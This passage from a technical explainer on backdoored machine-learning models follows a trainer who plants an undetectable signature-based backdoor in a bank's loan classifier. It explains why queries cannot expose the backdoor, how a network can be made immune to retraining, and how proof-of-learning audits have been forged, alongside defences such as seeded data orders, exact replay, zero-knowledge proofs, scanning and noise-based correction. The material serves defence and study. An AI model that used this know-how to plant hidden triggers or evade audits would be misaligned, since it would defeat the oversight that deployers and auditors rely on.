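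In all these attacks, anyone who learns the trigger can use it. The signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues doesn't have this problem, and an attacker can add it to any classifier.

In the simpler version they present first, the attacker divides the numbers in an input into n groups and chooses a secret pattern of n bits. Each bit specifies whether the count of non-negative numbers in one group must be odd or even, and the altered model checks every group. A given input passes with probability 2⁻ⁿ, but the attacker can make any input pass by changing at most one sign per group. When an input passes, the model outputs whatever answer the attacker has encoded in one further number. The flaw is that the model contains the pattern, so anyone who inspects the model can use the backdoor too.

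A digital signature removes this flaw. The owner uses a private signing key, sk, to compute a signature σ for a message, and anyone with the matching verification key, vk, can check it. Knowing vk doesn't help anyone produce a valid signature. Snoogle puts only vk into the model and keeps sk.

The altered model treats each input as three parts: w, which is most of the application, a single bit y, and n bits σ. It computes

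h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y) under vk

h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ) otherwise

where h is the honest classifier. To get an application approved, Snoogle leaves w alone, sets y to 0 so that the answer is +1, signs (w, y) with sk, and writes the result into the places reserved for σ. Choi and Wu describe a variant in which a valid signature flips the model's answer.

The input must be large enough to hold all this. A common signature length is 512 bits, far too many to hide in the last digits of a loan amount. If each number in an application could hide ten bits, Snoogle would need 52 numbers, so a form with five fields is too small. A photograph has plenty of room.

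**Why queries reveal nothing.** The two models give different answers only on inputs with a valid signature. An examiner D who can only submit inputs therefore has a limited chance of telling them apart:

|Pr[D(h̃) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]| ≤ Pr[D submits an input with a valid signature]

Suppose an efficient examiner could, with noticeable probability, submit an input containing a valid signature. A forger could then run that examiner, answer each query with the honest model h, and test each submitted input with the verification key vk. Until a valid signature turned up, h and the backdoored model h̃ would give identical answers, so the examiner would behave as it does with h̃. The first input to pass the test would contain a forged signature. If no efficient method can forge signatures, no such examiner exists. For the same reason, genuine applications don't contain valid signatures by accident,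 so the backdoor doesn't affect the bank's accuracy tests.

A customer can't reuse a signature in a different application, because the signature covers w and would become invalid. Collecting many cleaned profiles doesn't help either, because a secure signature scheme resists forgery even by someone who has seen signatures on messages of her own choosing. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this by considering an outsider without any cleaned profiles. She can generate her own pair of keys, replace Snoogle's vk with her own in her copy of the model, and clean as many profiles as she likes. If profiles from Snoogle helped her find some other weakness in the classifier, the ones she made herself would help just as much.

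Inspection can reveal the backdoor because the network has to contain a part that verifies signatures, running alongside the ordinary classifier. An expert who traced the connections could find that part and remove it, although she couldn't use the backdoor without the secret key sk. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some lattice-based signature schemes need only a shallow network, which might look more natural, but they don't prove that it would escape notice.

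The backdoor survives further training if its verification part ends in a ReLU or an on-off switch. That part always rejects ordinary applications, so the gradient for its weights is zero, as in Hong and colleagues' silent neurons.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that any network can be made immune to gradient descent. The attacker makes three copies of the network and adds a neuron that takes a majority vote of their outputs. Changing one weight affects at most one copy, and the other two still determine the majority. The gradient is therefore zero for every loss function, so gradient descent leaves the network unchanged.

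This proof relies on neurons that output only 0 or 1, which modern networks rarely use. It also doesn't cover random noise added to all the weights at once, which could alter two copies together. A bank that tried to update the classifier with new applications would find that none of the weights had changed, which should make it suspicious.

### Comparing with a trusted copy

None of these attacks requires access to the original training run, and most need few resources. But the tampered model usually differs from the genuine one.

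| Attack | What the attacker uses | Difference from a trusted copy |
|---|---|---|
| Editing an image classifier by hand | The weights, 50 to 250 pictures, minutes to an hour | Changes to selected neurons and filters |
| Editing an agent's neurons | The weights, 23 to about 2,400 sessions, a few hundred small updates | Large changes to a few neurons in one layer |
| Further training | The weights, about 4,800 sessions (1,200 of them poisoned), one to four graphics processors | Widespread changes, as in honest fine-tuning |
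| Flipping bits | A program on the machine that runs the model | None in the file, one or more bits in memory |
| Adding a signature check | The model and a pair of keys | Extra neurons and connections |

If a bank downloads a supposedly exact copy of a published model, any difference is a warning. Comparison is harder when the file is meant to differ. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft advises users to compare every checkpoint with its stated base model. Lazarus changes a few neurons a lot, unlike legitimate fine-tuning, which makes small changes to many weights. Looking for this difference wouldn't expose a checkpoint like those of Syros and colleagues, because the attacker really did fine-tune it.

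Detecting an edit is less certain without the original model to compare against. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes Lazarus as detectable by advanced AI agents, but in tests by Zeng and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra identified 73 percent of the edited checkpoints and Claude Opus 5.5 only 56 percent. A purpose-built detector caught 32 of 35 edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. If one checkpoint in a thousand were backdoored, a detector with those error rates would raise about a hundred false alarms for each backdoor it found. The tested detector had also been trained on edits made by the same method, so it might do worse against a different one.

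Microsoft had not seen attackers use Lazarus by November 2026, according to Pogorelec. A Microsoft researcher told users that "reliable detection requires diff'ing against the original, unmodified weights". The bank can follow that advice for a model it downloads from a known developer, but not for the loan classifier, because Snoogle trained it and no clean original exists.

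## What can be checked at each point

The bank has no clean original to compare with Snoogle's classifier, so it has to judge the classifier by its training records and behavior. The table lists what each kind of tampering leaves behind and how a defender can use it.

| Point of intervention | Trace left | Check available | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Altered examples in the stored dataset | Filter the examples, search for known triggers | Examples that look ordinary one at a time |
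| Order of examples | The sequence of batches, if somebody logged it | Statistical tests, or comparison with an order computed from an agreed seed | Tests miss mild orders, and comparison misses a seed the adversary chose |
| Random numbers | The initial weights and other draws | Regenerate them from a seed nobody could choose | Draws that don't come from that seed |
| Training code | Source code, packages, compiler | Review them and replay the run with clean copies | Malicious code that the reviewer takes for ordinary code |
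| Finished model | A changed file | Compare hashes, verify a signature | Anything planted before the publisher signed |
| Any of these | An unusual response to the trigger | Scan the model, or add noise to its inputs | Triggers unlike those the scanner knows, edits larger than the noise allows for |

NIST's 2025 taxonomy uses "backdoor poisoning" for backdoors from poisoned training data and "model poisoning" for tampering with the model itself. It sorts the usual defences against backdoor poisoning into training data sanitization, trigger reconstruction, and model inspection and sanitization. These defences work on the dataset or the finished model. Checking the data order or the random numbers used in training requires records kept during the run.

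### Reading the order log

The training code should log each batch just before it computes the gradient, because a log made when the data is read from disk would not record tampering later in the pipeline. The log can list the examples in the batch and a hash of their contents, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit changes. Random shifts and flips usually change a picture's hash each epoch, so hashes that keep repeating would reveal that batches are being reused unchanged.

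The simplest test is to count how often each example is used. A standard shuffle uses every example exactly once per epoch, so counting reveals batch replacement immediately. Counting works less well if the data loader draws with replacement, because some examples then repeat by chance. In 100,000 such draws from 100,000 applications, about one application comes up eight or more times. If an attacker showed the classifier five chosen applications eight times each, the counts would be unusual but not impossible, since at least five applications repeat that often in about one epoch in 250.

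Extreme data orders also stand out, because they are very unlikely to arise by chance. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures in ten equal classes, which makes 1,563 batches of 32. A random batch contains pictures from only one class about once in 10³¹ draws. The chance that random shuffling puts all the batches in exact order of loss is one in 1,563 factorial, a number with 4,316 digits.

Each ordering pattern needs its own test. An auditor can look for sorting by computing the rank correlation between a batch's position and its loss, which is 1 for a sorted epoch and has a standard deviation of about 0.025 under fair shuffling. This test would miss the "oscillating inward" order that Shumailov and colleagues used, which alternates low and high losses and has a rank correlation of only about 0.001. A test that compared neighbouring batches would catch it. Both tests require each batch's loss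 at the time it was used, so the trainer has to save enough checkpoints for an auditor to recompute the losses.

A less extreme ordering of the training data can pass a check of one epoch but fail a check of many. A correlation of 0.05 in one epoch is two standard deviations from zero, which is unremarkable, but an average of 0.05 over 100 epochs is 20 standard deviations from zero. An attacker can avoid this by interfering only in the last epoch.

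Attacks on one group are easy to detect if the auditor examines the right group. In the district example, the attacker put all 500 defaulters but only 167 of the 500 sound applicants near the end of the epoch. A fair shuffle would put about 333 sound applicants among those 667, with a standard deviation of 7.5, so the attacker's count is 22 standard deviations too low. An auditor testing a million groups could set the alarm threshold at six standard deviations and still catch the attack. But the attacker can keep the overall mix of labels normal by moving sound applicants from other districts toward the end of the epoch and defaulters away from it, so a test that ignores districts would miss the attack.

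A failed test doesn't prove malice. A search of public code in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) found about 10,800 files that shuffle a dataset before cutting it into batches, and 290 that cut it first and then shuffle the batches. If the dataset is stored sorted by label, those 290 files produce single-class batches even with no attacker.

In the stronger check, which needs no statistics, the bank and Snoogle first number every application and fix the dataset by publishing its hash. They then draw a seed, and a published formula turns it into the order of the applications for each epoch. The logged order must match the formula's output exactly.

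Snoogle has to fix the dataset before it learns the seed. Otherwise, it could number the applications so that the shuffle produced any order it liked for one epoch.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.61 billion weights whose data order follows from a seed. In ordinary data loaders, the order also depends on how many machines share the work, so an auditor with one machine can't reproduce it. *OPEN-1B* instead defines a single stream of text, cut into windows of 4,097 tokens. The stream depends only on the seed and the list of data files, and the machines divide up the windows afterwards. An auditor can therefore work out which windows went into any update, although this doesn't show how the trainer chose the seed.

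### Drawing the seed together

Goldwasser and colleagues give three ways to protect the random numbers. The client can supply them, the trainer can prove that it sampled them correctly, or a group of servers can generate them together, provided at least one server is honest.

The bank's simplest choice is to supply the seed itself. If a regulator suspects the bank too, it is better for the parties to generate the seed jointly. Each party picks a random string and publishes a hash of it, padded so that nobody can guess the string. Once all the hashes are public, everyone reveals their strings and combines them bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they agree. If the bank picks 1011 and Snoogle picks 0110, the seed is 1101. The result is random as long as one party picks at random, because the hashes prevent anyone from changing their string after seeing the others.

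The last party to reveal can still work out the seed early and refuse to continue. If Snoogle revealed last and the others started again after each refusal, it could keep refusing until it got a seed it liked, so a refusal has to count as a failed audit.

An unpredictable public source can replace the servers. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) takes the seed from the previous block of a blockchain, so a trainer who prepared a model in advance would have to train again with the new seed. Snoogle must also commit to the learning rate, architecture and other settings before the seed is drawn. Otherwise it could try many settings with the same seed and keep the model it preferred.

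Testing the weights can't reliably reveal the cosine or collision backdoors of Bogdanov and colleagues, so it can't replace controlling the seed.

An agreed seed solves this problem. Both backdoors leave the first layer exactly as the trainer drew it, so the bank can regenerate that layer with a standard generator and compare every number, without any training. Snoogle couldn't get around this by searching for a convenient seed, because in the example with 1,000 inputs and 20 neurons, a given secret fits an honest first layer about once in 10²⁹⁷ draws. Defences that only improve the generator, such as RNGGUARD, don't provide this protection because they don't establish who picked the seed.

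All of this assumes the bank knows which training procedure it wants. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that verification is much harder when the client is also paying for expertise, because there is then no agreed procedure to check against.

### Replaying the run

A matching seed and log don't prove that Snoogle trained as it said, because it could have written a correct log but trained on different batches. Somebody has to repeat at least part of the computation to find out.

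*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced a scheme for this. The trainer saves the weights every k updates, along with a record of the data and settings used. A verifier loads one saved set of weights, repeats the next k updates, and accepts if the result W′ is close enough to the trainer's next saved weights W:

‖W′ − W‖ < δ

The tolerance δ allows for small differences in results across different hardware. To save time, the verifier repeats only the largest updates in each epoch, on the theory that a forged record must contain some suspiciously large ones.

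*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that both shortcuts let forgeries through. If every recorded update is far smaller than δ, the verifier's result will be within the tolerance whether or not any training took place. A forger who knows that the verifier checks only the largest updates can make those few genuine and invent the rest. The forgeries passed on two image datasets and took a fraction of the computation needed for training. A smaller δ would help, but it would also reject honest trainers, and nobody has a good enough model of hardware noise to set it precisely. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists resistance to forgery as an unsolved problem for the method.

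The noise arises because different processors add long lists of numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding errors. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, removed most of it by computing with extra digits and rounding after each layer. Sometimes, though, two processors' results still fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If one gets 2.4999 and the other 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded in close cases, and the auditor copies those decisions.

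With this method, three types of graphics processor produced identical weights for an image classifier with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. The auditor needed at most about 25 corrections per update. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. Storage is the main drawback, because the trainer can't predict which of its rounding decisions the auditor will need. The image classifier's log takes about 96 megabytes per update, or roughly 7.5 terabytes for the full 100-epoch run.

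Exact replay makes disputes easy to settle. The trainer and auditor each save hashes of the weights at regular points during training. If their final hashes differ, they use binary search to find the first point where they disagree, which takes ten comparisons for 1,024 saved points. A judge then repeats only the updates between that point and the one before it. Srivastava and colleagues considered a trainer who falsifies rounding decisions, and concluded that such a trainer could choose among slightly different models but couldn't plant an arbitrary backdoor. They leave a full analysis to future work.

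*Verde* (2025) criticises their method for assuming that rounding errors always stay in the extra digits, which nothing guarantees. It instead makes every processor add numbers in the same fixed order. Training a language model with about a billion weights this way took 1.6 times as long. Donaghy and colleagues used the same approach for OPEN-1B, and anyone can replay a single update of its pretraining on an ordinary graphics processor or laptop chip. No single machine could replay the whole run, so they propose that many volunteers check different updates.

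Checking only some updates leaves room for a small attack. If k of N updates are false and the auditor replays s of them at random, the chance of picking at least one false update is

1 − C(N−k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s updates from N. Take the backdoor that needed ten selected batches after ten epochs of ordinary training, and suppose the trainer's log lists ordinary batches in their place. With batches of 32, there are 15,640 updates in all. For a 95 percent chance of catching one of the ten, the auditor has to replay about 4,050 updates, or 26 percent of the run.

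In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) try to use this effort better when a client has paid somebody to fine-tune a language model. The trainer seals its records before learning which updates the auditor will check. The auditor then favours updates with unusual changes in loss or unusually large weight changes, but also picks some at random. In separate tests, Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 updates bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion weights.

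How much time this saves depends on the kind of cheating. In two cases where the trainer used the wrong learning rate, the audit took 49 and 67 percent less time than with purely random checks. When the trainer skipped updates, which left few unusual readings, it took 38 percent longer. These comparisons set the number of checks using knowledge of where the cheating was, which a real auditor wouldn't have. The method may also do poorly against batches chosen by gradient matching, since that search tends to select batches with small gradients.

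Xia and colleagues exclude harmful data that both parties fixed in advance. A perfect replay of training on poisoned data reproduces the backdoor, so the auditor's weights match the weights being checked.

### Proving the training in secret

Replay also requires the auditor to see the data and the weights. If Snoogle considers its methods a trade secret, it could instead provide a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic certificate that shows a computation was correct without revealing anything else about it. Checking the certificate takes far less work than repeating the computation.

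Producing it is expensive. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than the use of a finished model, because it involves far more computation, each step depends on the last, and much of it is random. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, compare several systems with their own:

| System | Model | Weights | Time to produce the proof | What it proves |
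|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT | Logistic regression | 1,000 | 600 s | Training |
| Confidential-DPproof | Logistic regression | 41,000 | 100 hours | Training with differential privacy |
| ZKAudit | MobileNet v2 | 3.5 million | 328 s per update | Training |
| Kaizen | VGG-11 | 10.1 million | 882 s per update | Training |
| zkLLMPoT | Four language models | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 s | One test result |
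| zkLLMPoT | Language model | 13 billion | 131 s | One test result |

With batches of 16, one epoch of CIFAR-10 takes 3,125 updates. At Kaizen's speed, proving them would take about 32 days.

The last two rows are much faster because they leave out the training. In zkLLMPoT, the trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor chooses test texts, and the trainer proves how well the model does on them. (Liang and colleagues estimated the times by adding up benchmarks of the main operations.) The commitment stops the trainer from preparing for the test or swapping in another model afterwards. It is no better at detecting backdoors than the bank's own accuracy test, because the auditor would include the trigger only by luck.

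Fine-tuning is a more realistic target, because the proof can be restricted to a small adapter. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers the whole update, including the gradient calculation. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 seconds of proving per update for a small adapter and 31.2 seconds for one twice the size. At 16.8 seconds each, 10,000 updates take about 47 hours to prove, which a company could accept for an important model. A laptop checks the combined proof in 0.13 seconds.

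A proof of training must also cover the random numbers, or it would certify a run that started from tampered weights. Vafa suggests that an honest party supply the randomness and the trainer prove the rest of the training. If the client's data are private, the two can train the model together using secure computation, which keeps each side's inputs hidden from the other. He adds that no standard cryptography can stop data poisoning, because proving what a trainer did with its data doesn't prove that the data weren't poisoned.

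### Signed files

Signing takes far less work and protects a different step. The publisher signs a hash of the model file, and anyone who downloads the model can check the signature, so a hosting site can't replace the weights unnoticed. The signature has to cover the whole package, since the chat-template attack left the weights alone and replaced another file. The check can't detect bits that an attacker flips in memory afterwards.

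A valid signature shows who released a model, unless somebody has stolen the signing key. The packages that attackers hijacked in late 2026 carried malware designed to steal credentials. A signature also doesn't show whether the model has a backdoor. If Snoogle signs a backdoored classifier, the signature is still valid.

A provenance record links the model's hash to hashes of its data, its code and any earlier model it came from. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that publishers of open models sign them and make checkable statements about the datasets they used. After an incident, an investigator who finds a bad dataset can use such records to trace every model trained on it. However, a record is only the publisher's claim that those data and that code produced the weights. Donaghy and colleagues support their claim by publishing the data, the code and checkpoints saved every 100 updates,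 so that outsiders can test it by replaying the training.

### Scanning the finished model

If the bank has only the classifier and no records, it can search the model itself for signs of a backdoor, but the published error rates for such searches are not reassuring.

The detector that Zeng and colleagues built for edited language models was wrong on about one checkpoint in ten, but they tested it on only 66, so its true error rates are uncertain. The 95 percent intervals are 77 to 98 percent for the detection rate and 2 to 26 percent for the false alarm rate. If one checkpoint in a thousand had a backdoor, a user could face from about 20 to almost 300 false alarms for each real one. A scanner like this is most useful for deciding which models to examine more closely.

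Trigger reconstruction, another of NIST's categories, gives a result that is easier to confirm, because the defender can test the recovered trigger on the model. It may work against data poisoning, since a poisoned model has to learn the trigger from examples, and a rule simple enough for the model to learn may also be simple enough for a defender to recover. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tests this idea on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, comparing how many examples it takes to install a rule with how many it takes to reconstruct it. The argument doesn't apply to the signature backdoor, which the model doesn't learn from examples.

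### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can sometimes disable a backdoor without knowing whether it exists. If a signature sits in the last part of the input, Choi and Wu suggest overwriting that part with random digits before it reaches the model. Similarly, the bank could round every requested amount to the nearest hundred dollars, which would remove the 13 cents. This works only if the bank guesses correctly where the trigger is. The bank cannot rely on further training instead, because the signature check can survive it.

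The bank can avoid guessing where an edit was made by adding noise to the whole input. In randomised smoothing, the method behind robustness certificates, it runs the model on many noisy copies of the input and takes the most common answer as its decision. No edit smaller than the certified radius can then change that decision, even one made with Snoogle's key.

The bank therefore has to know roughly how large Snoogle's edits are, so that it can add enough noise to block the backdoor without ruining the classifier. In one version of the cosine backdoor with 10,000 inputs, the key has length 20. At 97.7 percent agreement, the radius is twice the standard deviation of the noise, so blocking this key would take a standard deviation of 10. But noise of that size would shift each neuron's cosine by about 1,000 full turns, making the classifier's answers random with or without a backdoor. Goldwasser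 and colleagues point out that an adversary who knows the noise level can prepare for it by making larger edits.

Adding noise to the input also fails if the adversary has corrupted a whole neighbourhood of inputs. Suppose Snoogle wants one person to get a loan and makes the classifier approve every application close to hers. The classifier then approves all the noisy copies too. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by querying the model far from her application.

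The idea comes from an old method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a calculator is usually right, but somebody has rigged it to get 595 + 1,431 wrong. We can avoid the rigged sum by choosing a random number, say 212, and calculating (595 + 212) + (1,431 − 212) = 807 + 1,219 = 2,026 instead. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

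The same trick works on a model if the true answers follow a simple rule. Suppose the correct credit score is a linear function of the application x\*. The bank picks a random direction b and asks the model for the scores at x\* + b and x\* + 2b. If the scores are 5 and 7, the score rises by 2 with each step, so the score at x\* must be 3. The bank never submits x\* itself, so a backdoor that Snoogle activated in x\* has no effect.

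For a polynomial of degree d, the bank needs d + 1 points on the line. Vafa gives the argument for a finite number system, in which each point on a random line is equally likely to be any possible input. If the model is wrong on at most a share

1 / (3(d + 1))

of all inputs, then all d + 1 answers are correct at least two times in three. After 101 random lines, the most common result is wrong less than 0.4 percent of the time. This is much cheaper than training a new model. A general polynomial of degree 3 in 50 variables has 23,426 coefficients, but each line needs only four queries.

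With ordinary decimal numbers, evenly spaced points on a line no longer look like typical inputs. The 2024 paper therefore includes a method for choosing points on a line through x\* so that each point is equally likely to fall anywhere in the permitted region. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a method for yes-or-no rules that depend on only a few inputs or follow a shallow decision tree. In each case, they prove that the corrected answers are essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor. Their only assumption about the model is that it is accurate on average, which the bank can test.

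This kind of correction relies on strong assumptions about the data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no such method can work for every possible distribution, and real lending decisions may not follow a low-degree polynomial or a small tree. Real loan applications don't fill a region evenly, so a random line through one of them would soon reach files with negative incomes or impossible ages, where accuracy on genuine applicants doesn't guarantee that the classifier is accurate. For language models, Vafa leaves open whether text has any structure that would make this kind of correction possible.
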